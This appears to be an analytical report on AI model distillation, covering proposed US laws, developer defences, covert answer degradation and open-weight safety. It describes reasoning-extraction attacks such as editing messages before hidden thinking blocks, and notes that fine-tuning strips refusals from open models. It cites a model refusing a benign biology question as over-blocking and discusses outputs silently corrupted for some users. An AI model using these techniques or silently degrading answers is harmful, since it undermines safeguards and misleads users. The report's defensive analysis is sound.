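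The strongest measure in force is an indirect one, a Commerce Department rule that since 19 November 2026 has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Anthropic had argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since a company still needs chips to collect outputs and train on them. Reuters pointed out that distillation also undercuts the controls by letting developers do more with fewer chips. Both effects are possible, but distillation evidently can't replace the chips, since Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

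Congress has considered more direct measures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection by late July. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. She also wanted the government to put Chinese laboratories implicated in distillation on the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may export to them.

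Critics think the bill's definition of distillation is too broad. According to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a news report from Taiwan, the definition relies heavily on whether someone broke a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A university group that trains a small model on 5,000 GPT answers could fall under the same definition as a company with 25,000 fake accounts. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. This seems a better test because it targets deception rather than distillation itself.

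The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill from October 2026, is more modest. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, argues that China can stay six to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if their funding falters.

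The Model Theft Act would also create a public list of distillation attackers. Critics object that the government could add a company on the word of an AI developer, often a competitor, and they want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The September advisory supports this requirement. Writing down which model DeepSeek copied, and when, would probably have revealed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out eight months after R1, so R1 could not have been distilled from it.

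## How do developers detect and obstruct distillation, and does it work?

A distiller asks harmless questions and pays for the answers, so a developer has to work out who is collecting them and why. Developers check their customers, use classifiers to recognise certain requests, and search for accounts that behave alike. They also try to limit what a distiller gains from accounts they miss, mainly by hiding the model's reasoning.

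### Checking customers and their accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. This keeps out companies that apply under their own names. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had used most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

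Verification helps much less when the account is real. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a September disclosure by Anthropic, the campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys as well as fraudulent accounts. A stolen key comes with a genuine customer's name and payment history. A reseller can have its staff pass an identity check and then sell access to anyone.

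An account's usage is harder to fake than its paperwork. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI tell US companies to compare how much an account uses with what its subscription costs. They also suggest looking for new accounts that reach their limits immediately, or that send as much traffic as a large business. One person doing everyday tasks probably wouldn't use a cheap personal subscription day and night from its first hour.

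Distillers can avoid these signals by spreading the work across many accounts. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June averaged only about 26 exchanges a day. Resellers can also make ordinary use look like distillation, since hundreds of people may share one very busy account.

### Recognising a campaign

Anthropic says distillers repeatedly used a prompt that told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A legitimate customer, such as a bank, could send the same prompt. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

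Individual requests for the model's reasoning are easier to detect. By October 2026, Anthropic had put a two-stage classifier for them on its main commercial models. According to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the company had blocked attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

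That error rate is less of a problem here than in biology, where harmful requests are so rare that almost every flag is wrong. Suppose distillers send 1 million of a company's 100 million requests, and a classifier catches 90% of theirs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900,000 requests correctly and about 99,000 wrongly, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. But the 99,000 mistakes might fall mostly on a few customers, such as companies that test AI models.

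On 24 November an anonymous user on the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had wrongly accused their firm of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the firm trains no models but runs automated benchmark tests whenever it changes its AI settings. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) points out that there is no evidence for the story. The user didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented by 26 November. Still, such a mistake would be easy to make, because benchmark tests send the same batch of questions repeatedly. A firm would also probably struggle to prove within a day that it isn't training a model.

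To find the rest of a campaign, developers look for accounts with matching prompts, payment methods or timing. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because resellers run networks in which a new account replaces each banned one. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters". A distiller can make the links between accounts harder to find by using different types of account, as Moonshot did.

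No single company sees a whole distillation campaign. The three agencies describe distillers who spread their requests across developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and services that resell many companies' models, and whose software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Some of these services automatically hide who the user is. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want companies to compare activity across all these routes. If one provider wrongly suspects a firm, this sharing could lead others to suspect it too.

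### Resellers and bought conversations

The defences so far rely on the distiller writing the prompts and sending them to the model. According to ClawBeat's summary, some laboratories instead silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, some fed it conversations between users and the laboratories' own models, and others bought transcripts from resellers.

When someone asks a Chinese chatbot to fix a spreadsheet, the company behind it could forward the question to Claude without telling them. A classifier that searches for repetitive prompts will find nothing because real people wrote the requests, although Anthropic might still notice the volume of requests or link the accounts sending them.

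The developer can't even do that when a laboratory buys transcripts from a reseller. The reseller's customers had their own reasons for asking, and their conversations became training data only after the reseller sold the transcripts. The laboratory that bought them never contacted Anthropic. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that this route remains hard to catch.

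Anthropic can still act against resellers as a group, whatever their customers are doing. It can also minimize the useful training material in transcripts, mostly by leaving out the reasoning.

### Protecting the reasoning

Distillers put a lot of effort into getting reasoning traces. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges aimed at the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in one Alibaba operation, up from the 28.8 million it reported in its June letter to senators. Anthropic also found that a student model trained on Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

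The simplest protection is to hide the reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the API leaves out the model's reasoning by default. API users can request a summary but never get the original text. This also limits honest users, since a programmer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file has to rely on the model's own summary. The 71.8% score suggests that summaries may still teach a student model a good deal.

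Users could still extract Claude's hidden reasoning through the API. Each time a user's software sends a new message, it also resends the earlier conversation, including Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the model can read and the user can't. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could change the messages before one of these blocks to make Claude write out the hidden text. The company calls such editing a common and publicly documented distillation technique.

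Since Fable 5.1, the API has checked that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and it returns an error if anything has changed. A developer can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and the model then continues without that reasoning.

For Fable 5.1 and the smaller models of that period, the rule covers only API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees most distillation there, but a distiller could still avoid the rule by using a key stolen from an older account. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account.

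Many honest developers also edit earlier messages. Software that runs an agent for hours often replaces old messages with a summary to save space, or adds a reminder and deletes it afterwards. Anthropic provides tools for these jobs, but developers have had to rewrite their software to use them. Removing the thinking blocks avoids the rewriting, but it can make the model write significantly more tokens, and Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. People who use Claude through Anthropic's apps don't have to change anything.

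Two further limits stop distillers from taking thinking blocks elsewhere. Earlier models can't read Fable 5.1's blocks, so a distiller can't use them with an older model that has weaker safeguards. On several models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. If Anthropic bans an account, its owner can't simply continue from the saved transcripts on a new one. This also makes transcripts from a reseller less valuable, because the buyer gets Claude's answers but can't unlock the reasoning from another account.

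Anthropic has also become stricter with requests that its classifiers catch. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 answer requests flagged for distillation and told the user. By December, it was blocking attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of passing them to another model. Falling back to a weaker model makes sense in biology, where the weaker model's answer should add less danger, but it is a poor defence against distillation because Opus 4.8 was also worth copying and a distiller could train on its answers too.

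OpenAI faced the same problem in the campaign it disclosed in September. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a response that combines model training with safeguards, detection and enforcement.

### Making answers harder to learn from

Researchers have also looked for ways to let people read a model's reasoning while making it bad training material. The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), by Savani and colleagues. It changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token:

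p̃(v) = (1/Z) exp( (1/τ) log p(v) + λ Δ(v) )

Here p(v) is the teacher's ordinary probability for token v. The temperature τ controls how random the text is, Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Δ(v) estimates how much learning to write v would harm a student's performance.

The developer doesn't know what student the distiller will train, so it estimates Δ with a small model of its own, called a proxy student. It first calculates g, the change to the proxy's parameters φ that would most quickly make it worse at some task. It then compares a slightly worsened proxy with a slightly improved one:

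Δ(v) ≈ [log q(v; φ + εg) − log q(v; φ − εg)] / 2ε

In this formula, q is the proxy's probability for the token and ε is a small number. If the worsened proxy gives a token a higher probability than the improved one does, learning that token should make a student worse, so the teacher uses it more often. In this invented example, the teacher chooses the next word of a solution at a temperature of 1.

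| Next word | Ordinary probability | λΔ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Then" | 60% | −1 | 19% |
| "Next" | 30% | +1 | 72% |
| "So" | 10% | 0 | 9% |

The teacher model's choice of any one word makes little difference to a reader. Over a long solution, many such choices are meant to produce text that reaches the right answer but is poor training data for a student model.

In practice, raising λ makes the teacher's answers somewhat worse for honest users, though the student's results fall faster. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) compares the method with the cruder one of making the teacher more random. When both methods left the teacher equally accurate, antidistillation produced a substantially less accurate student. The developer also has to run the proxy twice for every token, which is expensive for a service with millions of users.

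The altered text often contains recurring, noisy oddities that honest users have to read and that distillers can use to recognise it. This is a practical weakness because the three US agencies say that Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect defensive measures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to take detectability into account. It describes the earlier methods as different solutions to one problem, in which the developer picks the permitted changes to its text that would do the most harm to a student model trained on it. Antidistillation sampling solves this greedily, by making each answer as harmful to the student as possible without considering the whole collection.

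A distiller may also be able to repair the damage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths (λ = 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18) and concluded that such defences break easily once the student goes through reinforcement learning. This is plausible because a student that learns from whether its own attempts succeed can drop bad habits it picked up from the teacher. Companies that build strong reasoning models normally use reinforcement learning anyway.

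The models in that experiment were tiny. The student had 0.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 5,000 times as many, so the result may not carry over. The defence at least partly failed if the student ended up better than reinforcement learning alone would have made it. Otherwise, the distiller gained nothing from the spoiled text and the defence worked. For now, antidistillation sampling seems to raise a distiller's costs, but developers would be unwise to rely on it alone.

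### Proving the copying afterwards

A developer that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it. One way is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's text that readers don't notice. In a simple version, a secret key marks half of all tokens as "favoured" at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Ordinary text should contain about 50% favoured tokens. If G of the T tokens in a text are favoured, the developer can calculate

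z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 560 favoured tokens out of 1,000, z is about 3.8, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts.

A student trained on watermarked text may pick up a weaker form of the same preference. If the preference were a tenth as strong, the student would write about 506 favoured tokens in every 1,000, which is indistinguishable from chance. But over 100,000 tokens it would write about 50,600, and z would again be 3.8. So the developer could detect the weaker preference by collecting 100 times as much text from the suspected copy, which is easy when the copy is public.

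Anthropic has put a statistical watermark in all text from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company presents it as a way to show where text came from, not as a defence against distillation. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect quality, add hidden characters or carry information about the user. It could help show that a model was trained on Claude's text, but not which account collected that text.

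Even that would be hard to prove. People publish a lot of text written by Claude, so a company could pick up the pattern innocently by training on ordinary web pages. A company that deliberately distilled Claude could weaken the pattern by translating or rewriting the answers before training on them, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did with o1's answers, though for other reasons.

A developer could plant a more specific signal, called a fingerprint, by training its model to give an odd, invented answer to a question that nobody would normally ask. It could then put the question to a rival's model, much as mapmakers have sometimes drawn a nonexistent street to catch copiers. A match would be much harder to explain away than a slight preference for certain words. But the fingerprint works only if the distiller collects that answer and keeps it in the training data, and filtering out strange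 answers may well remove it.

Neither method can recall a copy once people have downloaded it. Proof of copying would be more useful in court, or to a government deciding whether to put a company on a list of distillation attackers. Anthropic's evidence for its February accusations was mostly about who collected the answers. A mark in the finished model would be better evidence that they had used those answers to train it.

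### Should developers secretly give worse answers?

The advisory's most controversial recommendation is that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the campaigns yield less. A distiller can easily notice a block, and may lose only a few seconds if its software switches accounts automatically. If the answers are subtly worse, the distiller keeps paying for them and may ruin a training run before finding out.

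Some users suspected of distillation are innocent. If the firm on Hacker News was telling the truth, it could at least object because the accusation was visible. Under the agencies' proposal, it might have received slightly wrong answers for months and blamed its own software. The same could happen to a researcher measuring the model's accuracy, or a hospital that sends the same type of question thousands of times a day.

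Anthropic had already faced strong objections to hidden interference, over Fable 5's hidden limits on help with developing frontier language models. Some reports confuse these limits with measures against distillation. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, in which Anthropic wrote that the limits would work by modifying prompts or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It explicitly contrasted them with its measures against distillation, which users would be able to see.

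Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic made the limits visible within days, and these requests now fall back to Opus 5 with a notice.

Developers have a reasonable argument for hiding such limits. Attackers can learn something about where the boundary lies from every visible block, so a developer may have to block more widely to leave a margin. A hidden limit can be narrower and may disturb fewer honest people. But customers can't know whether the limit affects them, and anyone who gets a strange answer has reason to suspect it does, so the suspicion could easily affect many more people than the limit itself.

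What the developer changes also matters. Customers still get a correct answer if the developer withholds the reasoning or gives a shorter summary, but a deliberately wrong answer can harm anyone who relies on it, including people who use a product built on the model. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful to distillers without making them worse for legitimate customers. A company that can do this should have little need for secrecy, and could announce the general practice without revealing which accounts it applies to. Until then, developers would do better to block suspected distillers openly and give them a way to appeal.

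### Do the defences work?

Anthropic often closes accounts associated with distillation less than two hours after a campaign starts, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). That must sharply limit how much each account can collect. The speed of the bans is a better measure of their effect than the number of accounts banned. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands, but a single reseller network once ran more than 20,000 at the same time.

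The early classifiers seem to have been less successful. Fable 5 launched with them, so if Moonshot did use it to train Kimi K3, the classifiers failed to stop a large campaign in the first few weeks after its release. But that allegation is unproven, and Anthropic introduced the limit on editing conversations only afterwards, so the case can't show how well the newer defences work.

Before October 2026, outsiders had no before-and-after figures showing whether these defenses worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. That reduction is specifically in reasoning tokens. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers now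 extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them.

This is a large effect if it holds, but Anthropic estimated it from its own traffic. The estimate would leave out any campaign the company failed to notice, and it is more likely to miss distillers who hide well. It also excludes ordinary answers, which distillers can still collect or buy. Anthropic says that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

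OpenAI used a different kind of test, measuring how often attacks managed to extract its models' reasoning. In these internal tests, the attacks' average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

Blocking all but 0.2% of attempts is a strong defence against distillers because they need thousands of successes, though it would be a weak one against someone who needs 20 answers for a weapon. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project used 10,750 training examples. If every attempt had an independent 54% chance of producing a usable trace, collecting that many would take about 20,000 attempts. At 0.2% it would take about 5.4 million, and a campaign of that size is much easier to notice. This calculation may overstate the number of attempts needed,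 because 0.2% is an average over the attacks OpenAI tried, and distillers would use whichever attack works best or invent a new one.

Making attacks slow and expensive is therefore a better strategy against distillation than against weapons work. A distiller has to succeed thousands of times and cares about the cost of each success. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September it also resumed charging for blocked requests. The charges should hurt a campaign with millions of failed attempts far more than a customer with one request blocked by mistake, but they don't affect someone paying with a stolen card.

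The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is still the best outside evidence that the defences matter. This evidence is weak because it relies on a single anonymous account of what caused the delay, but that account is consistent with the companies' figures.

Even if developers fully protected a model's reasoning, distillers would still have a lot to train on. In Anthropic's test, the student trained on summaries scored only 8.6 percentage points below the one trained on full traces. How much either student gained from training on Claude's outputs depends on how well it could already fix bugs, but for many purposes a company could probably build a useful model from summaries and finished answers alone. Anthropic can't withhold the answers, because customers pay for them.

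The defences also cost the developer money. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. Each trillion would have brought in $10 million at Fable's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. Anthropic concedes that doing nothing is easier for an AI company, since distillers are paying customers and good defences are expensive. It is urging other developers, platforms and resellers of computing to build their own defences, because distillers who can't copy Claude can turn to a model with weaker protection. A company that defends its models well may therefore lose revenue without slowing the copying much.

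## Do the restrictions still help when capable models can be downloaded?

If Claude or GPT refuses a request, the user can try an open-weight model instead. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and anyone with enough computing power can run it without Moonshot knowing. If K3 could help with a weapon as well as Claude can, Anthropic's biology classifier would inconvenience scientists while stopping almost nobody who wanted to build one. The value of the restrictions depends heavily on how far open models trail hosted ones.

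### What comes with a download

Most of the controls on hosted models are separate from the model. Classifiers run on the developer's computers, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. That person also needs no account, so the developer can't vet or ban them and has no record of their questions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, adds that once the weights are released, the developer can't withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards when a weakness appears. Moonshot therefore can't switch off K3 the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours in June.

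The largest open models, such as K3, are far too big for a home computer, so many people use them through hosting companies, which could add their own classifiers. But if one host blocks a user, the user can switch to another or rent hardware to run the model. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

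A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is part of its parameters, but that training is easy to undo. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. A user may not need the skill to retrain a model this way, because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models.

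Safeguards can also disappear by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method applied after a model's main training to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects. It was among the most tamper-resistant methods then available, yet it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could disable the model's safeguards in the same way without noticing.

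### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between the release of a hosted model and that of an open model that performs about as well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has estimated the lag for individual models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch AI averages the lag over the best open models of a period.

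| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
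| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate. It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a shorter lag in cybersecurity in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

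None of these lags is for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields. The closest evidence from biology tests is more than a year old. In August 2025, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be as capable as possible in biology scored about the same on SecureBio's four tests as o3, a hosted OpenAI model released about four months earlier. More recently, CAISI tested models on olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, Opus 4.8 79.5% and Claude Mythos Preview 83.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance.

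In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and an expert colleague asked several models how a chemical treatment removes human cells from clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The colleague gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and K3 85% each and Opus 5 75%, though K3 also got 75% when run at Opus 5's effort setting. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question with one grader is only an anecdote, but it is a good example of the effect of over-blocking, since the researcher still got the answer from a model that no one was monitoring.

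A better estimate for biology should be possible. SecureBio now publishes an index of models' biology abilities, built with the same method as Epoch AI's general index and covering models from nine companies. Anyone could use it to calculate a lag in months.

### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, the same idea as the "adaptation buffer" it expects strong safeguards to provide. The lag protects people only because of the restrictions. If Anthropic and OpenAI answered every biology request, an attacker could use the hosted model on the day it came out.

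In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to find and patch flaws. In biology, governments and companies could use the months to tighten screening of DNA orders, improve outbreak detection, or use the restricted models to help prepare vaccines and treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations has a target of developing vaccines within 100 days, which would just fit into a four-month lag, but building vaccine factories or passing a law to screen DNA orders takes years.

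If a novice needs a certain level of AI ability to make a known weapon, the restrictions delay access to that level once, by a few months. After an open model reaches it, restricting later models doesn't help. Supporters of the restrictions can reply that by the time an open model matches this year's Claude, next year's will be out and restricted too. But that helps only if the danger depends on having the newest model.

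The restrictions probably no longer delay access to the level of capability that first worried developers. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to the reasoning model in GPT-5 in August 2025. Ten months later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated equal to a later, stronger model in the GPT-5 series. CAISI compared general ability, so GLM-5.2 might still be weaker in biology. Losing the delay may also have done little harm so far, since the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found that they did not transform what novices could do.

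The current restrictions matter more for the help that Mythos-class models add, especially for trained people working on novel weapons. If that help is real, delaying access to it is more useful because no open model is known to offer it. Open models could also fall further behind. Moonshot expects to release models less often if it loses access to overseas chips, and defences against distillation may slow it further.

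### Do distilled models lose the safeguards?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards, but it gave no test results. The argument includes two claims, that the accused companies' models have weak safeguards and that distillation is the reason. Government testers have tested the first claim to some extent.

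CAISI asked several models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were right, so a confident wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards.

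CAISI also ran the US models with their classifiers on and the Chinese models without any. This fairly reflects what users encounter in practice, because someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home has no classifier. But the classifiers may account for much of the difference, so the comparison can't show whether Z.AI's refusal training is worse than Anthropic's.

The other evidence is mostly from cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it build working attacks step by step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either. According to an article in Just Security, a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it for help with hacking and online fraud. The article's author wants the US government to hold back Chinese developers,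 but the result comes from CAISI's tests.

These models have weaker safeguards in practice than hosted US models, though the evidence for this in biology comes from one short set of questions. The claim that distillation contributes to the weakness is an inference, since a company can also have weak safeguards because it spent little on them. Testing the claim would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers and comparing how often each version refused.

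A student model learns from whatever text its developer chooses. If the developer kept the teacher's refusals in the training data, the student would learn to refuse some requests, but a company collecting solutions to coding problems has little reason to keep them. The teacher's classifiers don't carry over to the student. A company that trains a model without distillation also has to add safeguards, so distillation adds to the danger mainly by making the model capable sooner.

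Distillation may not carry over every ability equally. K3 came close to Fable 5 on the general index that SCSP used, but in 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. One possible reason is that hosted models' safeguards block many requests about hacking, so a distiller can collect few good examples.

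If that is right, biology restrictions could also make Fable's biology abilities harder to distill, because a distiller who asked Fable about biology before August would mostly have received an Opus model's answers. But K3's developers may have cared less about hacking than about general coding, and the two institutes tested only K3's cyber abilities.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

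If safeguards added after training are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 biology papers on sensitive subjects. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

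The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version where they couldn't compare the options. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

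The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what other safeguards had survived. That is still a small amount of training, and a later estimate puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle for an attacker would be finding good material. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

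A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone supplies it, for instance through a web search. A strong model could explain a paper and apply it to a problem, which a novice couldn't do, though access to the text alone may add little help, since a person who can find a paper could also read it. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using supplied information, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. Teaching the models false biology didn't improve on filtering and sometimes made matters worse.

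For a hosted model, the same limit could be useful. A developer could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and give vetted scientists a database that contains it. An unvetted user who jailbroke the model would then have less to extract.

These models were tiny by current standards (K3 has about 400 times as many parameters), and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts for itself. But in later experiments, at least at small scale, filtering tended to reduce knowledge of the removed subject more as models grew. Filters can also become more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and removing them entirely wastes good data.

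In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by interrupting training at intervals to push the model away from a subject. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much further training to restore the knowledge as they would after filtering alone. That is a large gain, but nobody has shown it on a model big enough to be worth misusing. Medicine is also an awkward stand-in because it's one of the subjects developers most want their models to know.

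### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing a model, developers can also test what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company asked whether an attacker could train the model up to OpenAI's High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biology abilities of open models in general.

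For the first question, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals, then used OpenAI's own methods to train it on biology problems and on searching the web. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too.

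OpenAI found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It hadn't given the competing models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI accepted that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology.

This test was much more realistic than counting the released model's refusals, and other developers could copy it. But if every developer relies on the second question, each can release a model slightly better than the last open one, and ten such releases add up to a large improvement. The first question avoids this problem because it uses a fixed level, as long as the developer sets that level well and is willing to cancel a release.

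OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss. The model's biology scores still matched o4-mini's, a hosted model of similar general ability that had trained on the full datasets. Half the data was evidently enough to learn from, which suggests that filtering has to be nearly complete to work.

Developers can gain time for outside testing by releasing a model in stages, an approach discussed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). K3 is an example, whatever Moonshot's reasons were. It became available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July, and the UK and US institutes published their first test results on 23 July. Eleven days is enough for a few automated cybersecurity tests, but far too short for a laboratory trial in biology.

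### Models built for biology

Developers train some of the most relevant open models on DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use them to predict the effects of a mutation or to design a new molecule. These models are usually open-weight and much smaller than chatbots, so they are easy to share and modify. The nonprofit NTI (2026), which works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that more companies now offer biological design through websites or APIs while keeping the weights private. Those companies could vet their users as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

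Developers of open biology models have usually filtered the training data as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

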